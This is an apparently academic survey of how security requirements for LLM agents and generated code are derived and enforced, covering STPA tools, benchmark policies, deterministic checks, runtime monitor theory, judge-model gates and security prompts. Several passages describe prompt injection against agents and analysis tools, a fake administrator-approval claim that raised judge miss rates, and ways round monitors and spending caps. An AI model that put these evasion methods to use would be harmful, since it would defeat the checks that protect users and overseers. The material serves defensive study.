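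The 98% for loss scenarios is hard to accept as it stands, because the prompt also contained hazards from other systems in the handbook, including a satellite and a nuclear plant. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 linked to these hazards, such as "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection". The annotators rated all 22 as correct and useful, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by arguing that a scenario may link to a hazard without involving a particular command. But an engineer who wanted rules for the brakes could use at most 27 of the 50. Plausible output is a problem because each sentence is sensible, so a reviewer who judges the sentences one at a time may not notice that some are about other systems.

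The ratings also don't measure missed hazards, because the prompt asked for exactly 50 items and nobody compared them with a full expert analysis. A smaller test in the same paper does measure omissions. GPT-4o had to decide, for 75 pairs of a hazard and a loss, whether the hazard could lead to the loss. It found every link marked in the handbook and added others, some of which Raeisdanaei and colleagues think the handbook should have included. This test compares the model with experts, but the model only had to connect hazards and losses that the experts had already written down.

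Shostack argues that finding threats forces designers to decide which requirements matter. A team that receives a finished list from a language model can skip that decision, and may then not notice that the list leaves out the loss it cares about most.

### 5,138 candidate requirements

Automated tools can also produce far more requirements than people can practically review. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) needed a security and safety policy for an agent that works with electronic medical records, with tasks such as checking patients' records and ordering medication. The benchmark they used didn't include one, so they first had GPT-5.2 write 50 rules from a description of the agent's job and tools. To make the policy more comprehensive, they then ran an automated STPA tool with GPT-5, which returned 5,138 candidate requirements.

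| Step | Requirements left |
|---|---|
| Output of the STPA tool | 5,138 |
| Random sample of 4% | 205 |
| Sort into 10 clusters by similarity of wording, then have a language model consolidate each cluster | 77 |
| Random sample | 20 |
| Split compound requirements into single ones | 43 |
| Remove duplicates | 38 |

Together with the first 50, this made a policy of 88 rules. Hong and colleagues automated the main steps so that their own views would not bias the policy, and they acknowledge that no expert judged the output. They later set aside 31 of the 88 rules as out of scope. Some of these weren't requirements on the agent, and the model had made up others that required things that were impossible with the agent's tools.

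How likely was a given requirement to survive? Suppose it appeared $k$ times among the 5,138 candidates in different words, and the consolidation step merged the copies without losing any. Its chance of reaching the final 38 is then roughly

$$\left(1 - 0.96^{k}\right) \times \frac{20}{77}$$

For a requirement that appeared once, this is about 1%. With ten copies it is about 9%, and it can't exceed 26% however many copies there are. Sampling therefore favours the requirements the tool repeated most, which aren't necessarily those that address the most severe threats. If only one candidate forbade ordering a drug to which the patient is allergic, that rule was almost certainly lost.

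This does little harm to the study, because Hong and colleagues wanted to estimate what proportion of plausible requirements program code can enforce, and a random sample is a reasonable way to do that. But a sample can't support a claim of completeness, because a single missing rule can leave an attack path open. Anyone who deployed the 38 requirements as the result of a hazard analysis would be assuming that none of the about 5,100 unread candidates was needed.

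Keeping all 5,138 candidate requirements wouldn't establish completeness either, since the tool may have missed hazards. Someone would also have to find the duplicates, contradictions and inventions before turning the rest into constraints. A better way to shorten the list would be to rank the candidates by the loss they prevent and keep at least one for every serious loss. STPA makes this possible by linking requirements to losses, but the ranking needs the expert judgement that the automated run left out.

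### Applying STPA to the analysis tool

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) treats the analysis tool as a system that can itself cause harm. The paper's tool reads a short file with the system's name, a description and its candidate control actions. A language model freely writes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates four slots for every control action, one for each way it could be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it cannot silently skip one. Each unsafe control action then gets a slot for a constraint.

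They then apply STPA to tools of this kind, an approach they call meta-STPA. The controllers include the language model, the code that validates its output and the engineer in charge. The hazards include an unlogged model call, a change in model version between runs, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

The result is a set of 29 principles, called a constitution. Its 21 Tool Principles govern how the model writes the analysis. For example, every constraint must include a testable condition and identify who is responsible for it, and the model must not invent safety standards. The 8 Meta-Safety Principles govern the software around the model, which must, for example, log every call and block the export of a report that failed validation.

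The principles constrain the analysis through the model's system prompt. Code also checks compliance with some of them, for instance by flagging vague words such as "adequate" in a constraint. A file in the released software maps each principle to the code that should enforce it, called an enforcement point, and an automated test confirms that this code exists. The mapping and test are useful to an auditor, but they don't show that the code works.

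Tetteh and colleagues say that a capable model can rediscover the principles from the tool's design alone. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 analysed the tool, and a keyword search matched their combined output to 18 of the 21 Tool Principles and all 8 Meta-Safety Principles. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, matched 12 and 3. However, all four models had the full constitution in their prompts. Several of its clauses specify which unsafe control action to report, so a match could simply be the model following instructions.

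Two controls partly answer this objection. With the same constitution, the weaker pair's analyses of three hardware systems matched none of the eight hazards, so the models were not just copying the prompt everywhere. When the weaker pair analysed the tool itself without a constitution, it matched an average of 4.7 of the eight, against 3.0 with the full constitution, so some of these hazards are evidently easy to find without help. But only the weaker pair ran without a constitution, so the stronger pair's perfect score remains weak evidence of rediscovery.

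On 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, the Tool Principles raised a model's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Adding the Meta-Safety Principles produced no further gain. Tetteh and colleagues expected this, because single requests do not test logs or export checks. That explanation doesn't fit the principle about tampered descriptions, since the requests also tested prompt injection. However, scores of 1.85 left little room for improvement. No safety engineers independently scored the analyses.

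### Errors that enter with the description

This helps with careless writing and with skipped cells in the analysis. It does much less to stop a wrong picture of the system from reaching every later rule, because the four slots exist only for control actions that the model has listed. In the tool's analysis of itself, GPT-4o produced 48 slots and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 248, and both analyses were complete by the tool's standard. At four slots per action, the models had listed 12 and 62 control actions for the same system.

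In the calendar example, an injected instruction could use `update_event` to add an outsider to a private appointment. If the description doesn't mention that `update_event` can change the attendees, the model may leave this action out. The analysis then has no slot for it, so it produces no unsafe control action and no constraint. The validators don't detect the omission because every existing constraint is specific and testable.

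*STRIDE GPT* had a fault with the same effect. Its planning model received only an alphabetical sample of the files, so it could miss directories late in the alphabet. On crAPI, a deliberately insecure practice application, the plan left out two of the six services, and the tool still reported the run as complete. The developers fixed this in version 0.20, which also checks every code snippet cited as evidence for a threat against the actual file. This check catches invented evidence, but it can't detect a service missing from the plan, because the analysis cites no snippets from that service.

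Deliberate tampering is harder to deal with. Under the last Meta-Safety Principle, the model must treat the description as data, ignore any instructions inside it and report them to the engineer. This is sensible, but the model has to follow the principle while reading the attacker's text. The list of enforcement points includes a concrete mechanism for most of the other governing principles, such as a log entry or a recorded hash (a short fingerprint of a file), but only "prompt-injection resistance" for this one.

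An attacker can also corrupt the analysis with a false statement that contains no instruction. Suppose she edits the calendar agent's description to say that all employees may read each other's appointments. The model can treat this sentence purely as data and still base its analysis on it. It would then miss the leak in an email that tells Bob about the medical appointment, and the derived rules would permit the email. Asking several models and comparing their answers, as the tool allows, wouldn't help much because they would all receive the same false sentence.

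The tool records a hash of the description for each run. If someone later changes the file, an auditor can detect the change by comparing hashes. But if the attacker edited the file before the first run, the recorded hash will match the tampered version. Somebody therefore has to compare the description with the real system before the analysis starts. For an agent, a program could do part of this, since the developer already has an exact list of the tools and their arguments and could reject any control structure that omits one. The people who run the calendar would still have to decide whether employees may read each other's appointments.

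## Which requirements can be stated as checkable rules

Even a complete list of requirements may include some that nobody can check. For example, one benchmark rule for agents is "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill". Another forbids an airline booking agent to help with a flight if the passenger has already flown any part of it. An auditor can apply the airline rule to a recorded cancellation by looking up whether any leg had departed, and a second auditor or a program would get the same answer. An auditor can't check the rule about unsafe requests this way because nobody has defined "unsafe".

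Hong and colleagues call this difference verifiability, a term from requirements engineering. A policy is verifiable if, given the policy and a record of the agent's actions, one can prove whether the actions satisfy it. They treat verifiability as a matter of degree and set no exact threshold. The usual defect in the policies they read was missing detail rather than ambiguity. For example, the rule about unsafe requests contains too little detail for anyone to verify whether an agent followed it.

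A rule can be verifiable without protecting against any threat. Hong and colleagues started from existing policies rather than threat models, and they deliberately did not sort the rules into security and safety. A rule requiring approval for refunds above $50 works the same way whether fraud or an honest mistake led to the request. Their figures therefore show how many of the written rules a program can enforce, not how many attacks those rules would stop.

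### What 80 benchmarks state

Hong and colleagues searched preprints up to March 2026 and found 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of tool-using agents. They then looked for the rules the agent is supposed to follow in each one.

| What the benchmark states | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No security or safety rules | 49 |
| Only general goals, with terms such as "unsafe" or "private" left undefined | 19 |
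| Verifiable rules for the agent | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for single tasks only | 2 |
| Unclear | 5 |

The top two rows make up 85% of the total. AgentHarm, for example, requires an agent to refuse to help forge a passport, but gives the agent no rule that safety takes priority over the user's instructions. Most people would agree that the agent should refuse. Privacy is harder, and the benchmarks conflict. One requires the agent always to ask before it shares private information, while another requires it to judge whether the social context is suitable.

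Hong and colleagues considered recovering the unstated rules from the test data, but found that the data was often inconsistent. In CRMArenaPro, a benchmark for customer-management agents, one task requires the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified. Another requires it to answer nearly the same question, so no single rule fits both.

All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the agent test agents with a narrow job, such as booking flights. This makes sense, because a designer can go through a short list of tools and decide what the agent must never do with each one. However, the other 20 benchmarks for narrow agents have no such rules, so a narrow job is evidently not enough. Benchmarks reflect what researchers pay attention to, and companies may write more precise policies for the agents they deploy.

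### Six kinds of check

In a second study, Hong and colleagues asked which verifiable rules program code can enforce. They used three policies: the airline policy from τ²-Bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents; the policy from CAR-bench, which tests in-car voice assistants; and the policy that language models had written for the medical-records agent in MedAgentBench.

They considered six kinds of deterministic check. The examples below are for an airline agent.

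| Kind of check | What the code does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Tests a tool call's arguments against known data | Before cancelling a ticket, verify that it belongs to this user |
| Schema constraint | Rejects output in the wrong format | Accept only a valid call to an airline tool or a message to the user |
| Temporal logic | Restricts the order of calls | Block all other tools until `authenticate_user` succeeds |
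| Information flow | Restricts where data may go | Keep other passengers' information from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Has code, not the model, ask the user | Require a confirmation step before `cancel_ticket` |
| Response template | Replaces the model's text with fixed text | Show a standard summary after a cancellation |

Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%) in the policies that Hong and colleagues studied: 42 of 51 in the airline policy, 17 of 18 in CAR-bench, and 34 of 57 in the medical policy. Many other sentences in the policies were not requirements on the agent. In the airline policy, Hong and colleagues counted 51 of the 120 sentences as in scope.

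Most of the checks are simple. API validation alone covers about two thirds of the 93 rules, and 88 of the 93 need neither temporal logic nor information flow. Doshi and colleagues' calendar agent needed both, because the right email depends on what the agent has already read and changed. Most airline rules can be checked using just the ticket and the database.

The 74% comes from only three agents, and one of the policies is synthetic. Without the medical policy, the share would be 59 of 69, or 86%. Hong and colleagues describe the 74% as a conservative lower bound, since other kinds of check may exist. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026) is consistent with this, reporting that automatically compiled rules cover substantially more of the MedAgentBench specification than earlier hand-coded checks.

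But some rules counted as enforceable have no working check. Of the 34 enforceable medical rules, Hong and colleagues implemented 23, and the benchmark already enforced one. The other ten require expert knowledge the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. If we count only rules with working code, the total falls to 83 of 126, or 66%.

A check also depends on where its inputs come from. In the experiments, the model supplied the user's ID as an extra argument to the cancellation tool, and the code compared it with the ticket owner's ID. A misled model that copied the owner's ID from the ticket would therefore pass, unless something outside the model confirmed that the ID belonged to the logged-in user.

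### Rules that resist

Hong and colleagues sorted the rules that code could not enforce into four kinds.

Style rules govern how the agent communicates. For example, the medical agent should stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgements. A program that searches for forbidden words can miss violations, because a sentence can express a judgement without using any of those words.

Rules against fabrication forbid the agent to state anything that did not come from the user or a tool. Checking such a rule requires comparing the meaning of each sentence with the sources. A response template avoids this comparison for a single message because the model can't choose the wording. This is feasible for a cancellation notice but not for a whole conversation.

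Procedural rules require steps in a certain order. For example, the airline agent should ask for the user's details before asking about the trip. Code can easily enforce the order of tool calls, but these steps take place in conversation, so the record of tool calls doesn't show them. A developer could enforce the order by splitting the work between two agents and starting the trip agent only when the agent that collects the details has finished, but this requires a different architecture.

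The remaining kind of requirement looks precise but depends on common sense. Under the airline policy, the agent must not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it, and someone has to decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a narrower rule that a program can check, which blocks the compensation tools until the user's reply is exactly "compensation". The table compares the original rule with this one and with a looser version that accepts any message containing the word.

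| What happens | Original rule | Exact match | Contains the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer writes "I'd like compensation for the delay" | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| The customer writes "Please pay me something for the delay" | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| The customer writes "I don't want compensation, just a new flight" | Forbids | Blocks | Allows |
| The agent offers a voucher unasked, and the customer replies "Compensation" | Forbids | Allows | Allows |

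Hong and colleagues call the exact-match rule weaker than the original, but it is also much stricter in places, since it rejects requests written as full sentences. It also doesn't check the agent's offer of compensation, which is what the original rule covers, because the offer is made in text and the check only controls access to a tool. An agent that offers compensation to every customer will get many one-word replies that unlock the tool.

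The exact-match rule might still be worth having if the company mainly fears that an attacker will get the agent to pay out when no customer has mentioned money, because the rule prevents that. It does very little to stop the agent from making overly generous offers. A developer needs to know which threat the company is worried about to choose between the versions, and the airline policy doesn't record it.

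*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends hard mechanisms wherever a policy's definition supports them, and probabilistic enforcement for fuzzy policies, such as a rule against flattering the user. It calls a rule that exists only in the prompt a "Pretty Please" request, which can guide a model but does not enforce anything.

### Prompt-only rules against enforced rules

Checks that block actions could also stop an agent from finishing its work. In a third study, Hong and colleagues ran the three benchmarks with and without the code-based checks, keeping the full policy in the agent's prompt in both conditions. Another language model played the user.

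| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records with a manipulative user, GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks on, the violation rate was zero in every row. The study's design guaranteed this, because it counted only violations that the checks can detect, and the checks reject every call in which they detect one. The rates without checks are more informative. A model with the rules in its prompt still broke at least one enforceable rule in a fifth or more of the tasks. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o, and newer models may well do better still.

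Some of the counted violations may not have been real breaches. To test the prompt-only agent, Hong and colleagues ran the same checks silently. When a check needed an argument that the ordinary tool lacked, they rolled the conversation back and asked the model to supply it. If the model couldn't, they counted the task as unsafe. Six of the 16 airline tools and six of the eight medical tools needed extra arguments. The in-car benchmark needed none, but its violation rate was still 21%.

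Task completion rose in every comparison between the ordinary tools and the same tools with checks. The gains were statistically significant for the in-car and medical agents, but not for the airline agent, which had only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues read through the runs and propose that completion rose because a blocked call returns an error message explaining which rule it broke, so the agent can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result. This is plausible, and it suggests that part of the benefit depends on well-written error messages.

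In the medical benchmark's original form, the agent composes its own web requests with two general-purpose tools, and 39% of tasks contained a violation. Replacing these with eight specific tools cut that to 23% even without checks, although task completion fell from 64% to 59%. With checks added, completion rose to 67%, which is not significantly better than the original 64%.

### What a monitor can enforce

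A precise rule can still be impossible to enforce while the agent is running. A check on tool calls can use only the run so far, not what the agent will do next or what it would have done with different input. According to *interwhen* (2026), even some definite-sounding rules, such as "always prefer option A by default", are difficult to check on an unfinished run. Softer ones, such as "respond as soon as possible", are even harder to check.

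Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of such monitors. His monitors follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break the policy. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, which in this technical sense are sets $P$ of permitted runs such that

$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n\;\; \forall y:\;\; x_{\le n}\,y \notin P$$

Here $x$ is a run, $x_{\le n}$ is its first $n$ steps and $y$ is any continuation. The condition means that every run that breaks the policy reaches a step after which no continuation can satisfy the policy. The airline rule is a safety property because once a run cancels a flight that has already departed, no later step can undo the violation.

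Schneider's example is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and the first `FileRead` moves it to "file read", where it refuses every `Send`. The strictest option for the calendar agent, which blocks `send_email` after any call to `list_events`, has the same form. Schneider warns that this captures the informal requirement only if `Send` includes every way of sending a message, some of which may lie deep inside the system. In Claude Code, the designers had missed one such way, `ping`.

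A requirement that something eventually happen is not a safety property. Suppose the calendar agent has moved a meeting and must tell the attendees. However long it has waited, it could still send the emails, so no unfinished run has definitively broken the requirement. SPEC2 instead requires the agent to send the emails directly after the update, and a check can refuse every other call until it does. But the agent may stop without sending them. Schneider makes this point about a seller who has taken a customer's money: a monitor can refuse every action except delivery, but it can't make the seller deliver.

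Adding a deadline in seconds doesn't help either. The result is a safety property, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing, so it cannot prevent the violation. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, accounts for this by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor on an email agent, for example, can block outgoing messages but not incoming ones.

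Strict confidentiality also can't be stated as a rule to check on a single run, because whether information leaks in one run depends on what would have happened in others. When the calendar agent tells Bob that the meeting is now at 3 pm, the new time reveals something about the private appointment only if the agent would have chosen differently without it, and a record of that run can't show this. Monitors described as controlling information flow therefore enforce a stricter policy, for example by treating everything in the model's context as a source. Schneider notes that such a substitute also enforces the original policy but may forbid acceptable runs; a policy that forbids everything, for instance, enforces any safety property.

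### Holding an action back

Schneider's monitors can only stop a program. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can also suppress or insert actions. They required a monitor to be sound (whatever it lets through obeys the policy) and transparent (it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the policy).

An edit automaton can both suppress and insert actions, so it can hold actions back until the run so far satisfies the policy and then release them. This lets it enforce any property of finite runs. In one example, a customer at a market must pay for any apples he takes. If he pays first, the automaton suppresses the payment, waits for him to take the apples, and then emits both actions together.

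This doesn't work if the program needs the result of each action before choosing the next. For such interactive programs, Ligatti and colleagues have a stricter definition, in which the monitor must let each valid action through before examining the next. Under that definition, if the program can attempt actions in any order, even edit automata enforce only safety properties. A tool-using agent usually needs the stricter definition, since the model waits for each result before it continues.

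Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a preprint, extends this theory to agents whose actions are irreversible, such as payments. A gate receives each proposed action, along with the record of actions already carried out and the answers to a fixed list $\Pi$ of yes-or-no questions. It must then decide before the action takes effect. Ray requires soundness for every possible stream of proposals, so an attacker may choose them all. In its general form, the main result applies to any policy $P$ that at least one run satisfies:

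$$\text{some computable gate is sound and transparent for } P \iff P \text{ is a safety property and } \mathrm{Good}(P) \text{ is decidable given } \Pi$$

$\mathrm{Good}(P)$ is the set of finite action sequences that can still be extended to a permitted run. "Decidable given $\Pi$" means that a program with correct answers to the questions in $\Pi$ can always determine whether a sequence belongs to this set. If both conditions hold, the gate blocks any action that would take the record out of $\mathrm{Good}(P)$.

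Ray's example of a policy that fails is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to allow or block it with no way to determine whether a confirmation will follow.

| Gate's decision | If a confirmation would follow | If none would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the payment | Correct | Unsound: the money has gone and the policy fails |
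| Block the payment | Not transparent: the gate altered a permitted run | Correct |

Each option fails in one of the futures, so no gate can be both sound and transparent. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but only if the payment can be delayed. The practical alternative is to change the policy to require confirmation before payment. The new rule forbids some runs that the old one allowed, but it is a safety property. The user-confirmation check in the airline example works for the same reason.

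A spending cap can be stated as a checkable rule. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $100 a day to any one recipient, and it proposes four transfers on the same day.

| Proposal | Day's total for that recipient if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $60 to Ann | $60 | Allow |
| $50 to Ann | $110 | Block |
| $40 to Ann | $100 | Allow |
| $50 to Bob | $50 | Allow |

The gate needs a running total of completed transfers to each recipient and a trusted clock to determine when a new day starts. With these, the cap holds even if an injected instruction controls every proposal. But the cap applies to each recipient separately, so an attacker with ten accounts can collect $100 in each, much as van Lamsweerde's thief got round the limit on PIN attempts.

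Ray also shows that a rule language can be too expressive to analyse. If rules can use two counters that go down as well as up and test them for zero, no program can decide in general whether a set of rules would ever block anything. A program can decide this if counters only go up and the language limits how rules compare and combine them. Caps, quotas and bans on sending after the user revokes access can all be written in this restricted language.

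### When the answer is a judgement

All of this assumes correct answers to the questions in $\Pi$. Ray's example of a question without a reliable answer is whether an email contains personal information. If a judge model answers it, the rule is still a safety property, but the gate will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the judge misses a share $\beta$ of violations, its errors are independent, and the agent proposes $H$ violations in a row. The chance that at least one gets through is

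$$1 - (1-\beta)^H$$

With a miss rate of 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets through is 64%. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but blocks more legitimate actions. Ray tested this trade-off on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of which were attackers' goals. With a target miss rate of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of the acceptable instructions. With a target of 5%, the calibration method set all 23 judges to block everything. This result is weak evidence about the judges, because each calibration used only 17 or 18 violations, too few for the method to certify a 5% miss rate even if a judge caught them all.

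An attacker who can change what the judge reads makes matters worse. If the changes raise the miss rate by at most $\bar\eta$ at any threshold, and the designer had calibrated the gate to a risk of $\delta$ per run, Ray's bound on the risk becomes

$$\min\{1,\; \delta + H\bar\eta\}$$

With $\bar\eta = 0.2$, the bound reaches 1 within five steps and so guarantees nothing. When Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the text, the miss rates of eight of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. He measured this at one fixed threshold, so the result doesn't show how each judge would do at a better-chosen threshold.

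Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Hong and colleagues found that blocked agents often recovered and completed the task safely. Ray ran 389 attacked tasks with and without a judge gating the agent's actions. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the gate, and five succeeded only with it. The gate helped overall, but a test that only scored the judge on recorded actions would not have revealed those five attacks.

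## Constraints written into the prompt

When program code cannot enforce a requirement, developers usually write it into the model's prompt. They often do this even when code could enforce it. The best measurements of how well this works come from code generation, where researchers can scan or attack the program a model has written. Most of these experiments start from a standard list of weaknesses or a security guideline, and few start from a threat model of the application.

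Developers of AI tools cannot count on users to supply security constraints. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched them do security-relevant tasks with a coding assistant. Nobody in the coding sessions put a security requirement in the first prompt, not even those who had just described the relevant vulnerabilities in the interview. The sample is small and everyone used the same assistant, but the result is a reason to put constraints in a default prompt.

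### General and specific wording

In the web shop, text from the search box must never change which command the database runs. A developer who asks a model to write the shop's code can state this requirement in the prompt at several levels of detail.

| Instruction | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|
| "Write secure code" | Which attacks matter here, and how to stop them |
| "Prevent SQL injection" | How to stop this attack |
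| "Use parameterised queries" | Where the code calls the database |

Specific wording leaves less for the model to get wrong, but the developer has to know the threat first.

*The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) compares four prompts for a small web application with a login page. The basic prompt asks for a "clean" login system. The second asks for a "secure and clean" one and is otherwise the same. The third adds a long list of guidelines from NIST's standard on digital identity, on matters such as password length, limits on login attempts and session timeouts. The fourth gives the model the guidelines and code it has already written, and asks it to list which guidelines the code meets and then change the code to meet the rest.

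They gave these prompts to five coding assistants, checked the code against a list of security controls, and attacked the running applications with password guessing, stolen session cookies and forged requests. Adding the word "secure" helped modestly and inconsistently. The guidelines clearly improved security, and the self-audit produced the most complete protection. Even the basic prompt produced parameterised queries, but protections that involve the whole application, such as session timeouts, were much less reliable.

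Singh and colleagues conclude that this kind of iteration is strictly required, which is more than their data support. The checklist draws on the same NIST standard as the guidelines, so two of the four prompts included much of what the reviewers would look for. No condition tested a second attempt without the guidelines. The scores also cover only security controls, so they don't show whether the extra controls broke anything.

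Other evidence favours specific wording. In *SecPI* (2026), a detailed security prompt gave a higher security ratio than a generic one for all four open models on CWEval, a test of secure coding. For QwQ-32B, the ratio was 57.5 with a neutral prompt, 66.1 with a generic security prompt and 77.6 with the detailed one. But even a generic reminder can lower scores on ordinary programming problems. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 73.1 on one set of these without the reminder and 69.0 with it.

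In *When AI Takes the Wheel*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) told nine models to make sure a Chrome extension "works correctly and securely". A static analyser, which examines code without running it, found dangerous data flows in 18% to 50% of the extensions, depending on the model. The models are now old and were not tested without the instruction, so the result shows only that the instruction did not prevent all such flows.

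A prompt can also include examples of code to avoid. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compared this with two other prompting strategies and with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on secure code. Fine-tuning removed the most weaknesses by a wide margin, followed by one of the other prompting strategies. Every method could remove SQL injection, but some fixes introduced new weaknesses, often in code the model had added to validate input.

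### Position and the instruction hierarchy

The developer also has to decide whether to put the rule in the system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation starts, or in the user's request. Model developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system text takes priority over the user's messages, and both take priority over material the model reads through tools. If a web page contradicts a rule in the system prompt, the model should follow the rule.

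The model learns this ranking from training examples, so it is less likely to obey an attacker, but the rules still have no separate channel. The hierarchy also helps only when two instructions visibly conflict. Suppose the email assistant's system prompt forbids sending customer records outside the company. If an incoming email asks for the customer list, the hierarchy determines which instruction the model should follow. But if an employee asks the assistant to send a supplier "a summary of last month", the model may fail to detect that the summary contains customer records. The employee and the developer may both want the records to stay private, so the hierarchy has no conflict to resolve.

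Most failures in code generation are of this second kind, in which the model leaves a flaw even though nothing in the prompt conflicts with security. A perfectly reliable hierarchy would not fix that. Security text can also have an effect outside the system prompt if no other instruction conflicts with it. Two of the experiments below added it to the request for the application.

### What naming the right weakness adds

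A threat model helps a prompt's author mainly by identifying the weaknesses that matter. BaxBench, a benchmark of 392 tasks, can be used to measure how much this helps. In each task, a model writes the server side of a web application. The benchmark tests whether the application works and then runs real exploits against it. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *BaxBench* and could exploit around half of the working programs that each model produced.

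The benchmark has three prompts. One has no security instructions, one instructs the model to follow security best practices, and one lists the weaknesses that the exploits will target. This last prompt works like a perfectly accurate threat model, at least for the attacks in the test. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reports the public leaderboard scores from October 2026 for Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. The last column below is the difference between the other two.

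| Security reminder | Program works | Works and no exploit succeeds | Works but is exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 56.1% | 30.1% |
| Generic | 84.7% | 66.1% | 18.6% |
| Names the tested weaknesses | 80.9% | 68.6% | 12.3% |

The generic reminder accounts for 10 of the 12.5 points gained in the middle column, and naming the exact weaknesses adds only 2.6. Naming them also cuts the share of programs that work and are exploitable by another third, from 18.6% to 12.3%. Correct knowledge of the threats makes this model's programs safer, but fewer of them work at all, so most of this drop doesn't show up as a gain in the middle column.

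These figures come from a single model that is strong enough to recall common weaknesses when prompted. They also measure only the weaknesses named in the third prompt, so they can't show whether the model gave less attention to others.

A wrong list may be worse than a general reminder. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared guidance about weaknesses relevant to the task with guidance about random ones. In one Python comparison, 90.8% of the programs were safe with the relevant guidance and 40.1% with the random guidance. This gap is much larger than the one between BaxBench's generic and exact reminders. One explanation is that a generic reminder lets the model choose the relevant weaknesses, while a list directs its attention to the listed weaknesses, relevant or not.

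### Stricter code and failed tests

Farinha tested a setup closer to real practice. His software takes the text of a programming task and a risk level, and returns matching requirements from a security manual he wrote. The coding model receives these requirements before it writes the program. The software has no access to the tests and doesn't use a threat model of the application.

He first ran 59 short Python tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 as the coding model. The share that passed every security test rose from 44% to 78%. The share that passed every functional test fell from 42% to 34%. The share that passed both rose from 20% to 31%, a difference that could be due to chance. A language model judged most of the results, and in two tasks it marked every security test as passed although the code had not run.

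On BaxBench's 28 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 produced 26 working programs without the requirements and 21 with them. The number that both worked and resisted the exploits rose only from 17 to 18. As a share of working programs, this was an increase from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21), mostly because fewer programs worked. With the reminder that names the tested weaknesses, 23 programs both worked and resisted the exploits.

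Some of this lost function was due to the tests. For example, the requirements led the model to set a minimum password length of eight characters, but the test logged in with `pass1`. Other programs refused to start with the benchmark's 11-character secret, or rejected a request that contained an undeclared field. Six programs worked without the requirements but failed with them. Four of these were stricter than the test allowed, and two contained ordinary errors.

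Farinha later reran code from a separate set of experiments, using passwords, secrets and card numbers that meet published standards. In one web framework, 20 programs worked and were secure with the requirements, compared with 17 without them. In the other, the total was 19 either way. He chose the new values after seeing the first results, so this is suggestive at best. A real company can still have the same conflict when a new password rule locks out its existing customers. A specification should state such rules so that the functional tests can follow them too.

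Strictness also makes security harder to measure. Programs written with the requirements more often rejected the inputs that an exploit needs, so the benchmark could not assess them. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) therefore gives no joint credit to programs that pass its security tests but fail the functional ones, because the security tests may never have reached the vulnerable part.

### Scanner findings in 400 applications

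Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, build web applications from 100 descriptions. Each agent built every application twice, once from the description alone and once with an added paragraph of mandatory security rules. The paragraph was the same for every application and came from the OWASP Top 10, a general list of web risks. Its rules included using parameterised queries, hashing passwords with a strong algorithm, setting secure session cookies, and keeping secrets out of the code.

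Security scanners reported an average of 20.1 findings per application without the paragraph and 13.5 with it, a fall of about a third. The effect was similar for both agents. It may have been smaller for the more complex applications, but the evidence for this is weak.

Nobody confirmed that any of the findings were exploitable, and most of the improvement was in basic settings such as security headers and cookie attributes. These are worth fixing, but a one-third drop in findings doesn't mean that the number of ways to break in fell by as much. A scanner would also have trouble detecting that a shop lets one customer read another's orders, because it has no information about who is allowed to see which orders.

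High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. But warnings about known high-severity vulnerabilities in outside packages rose from 198 to 344, because the agents had installed about twice as many packages. The number of these warnings per installed package did not rise.

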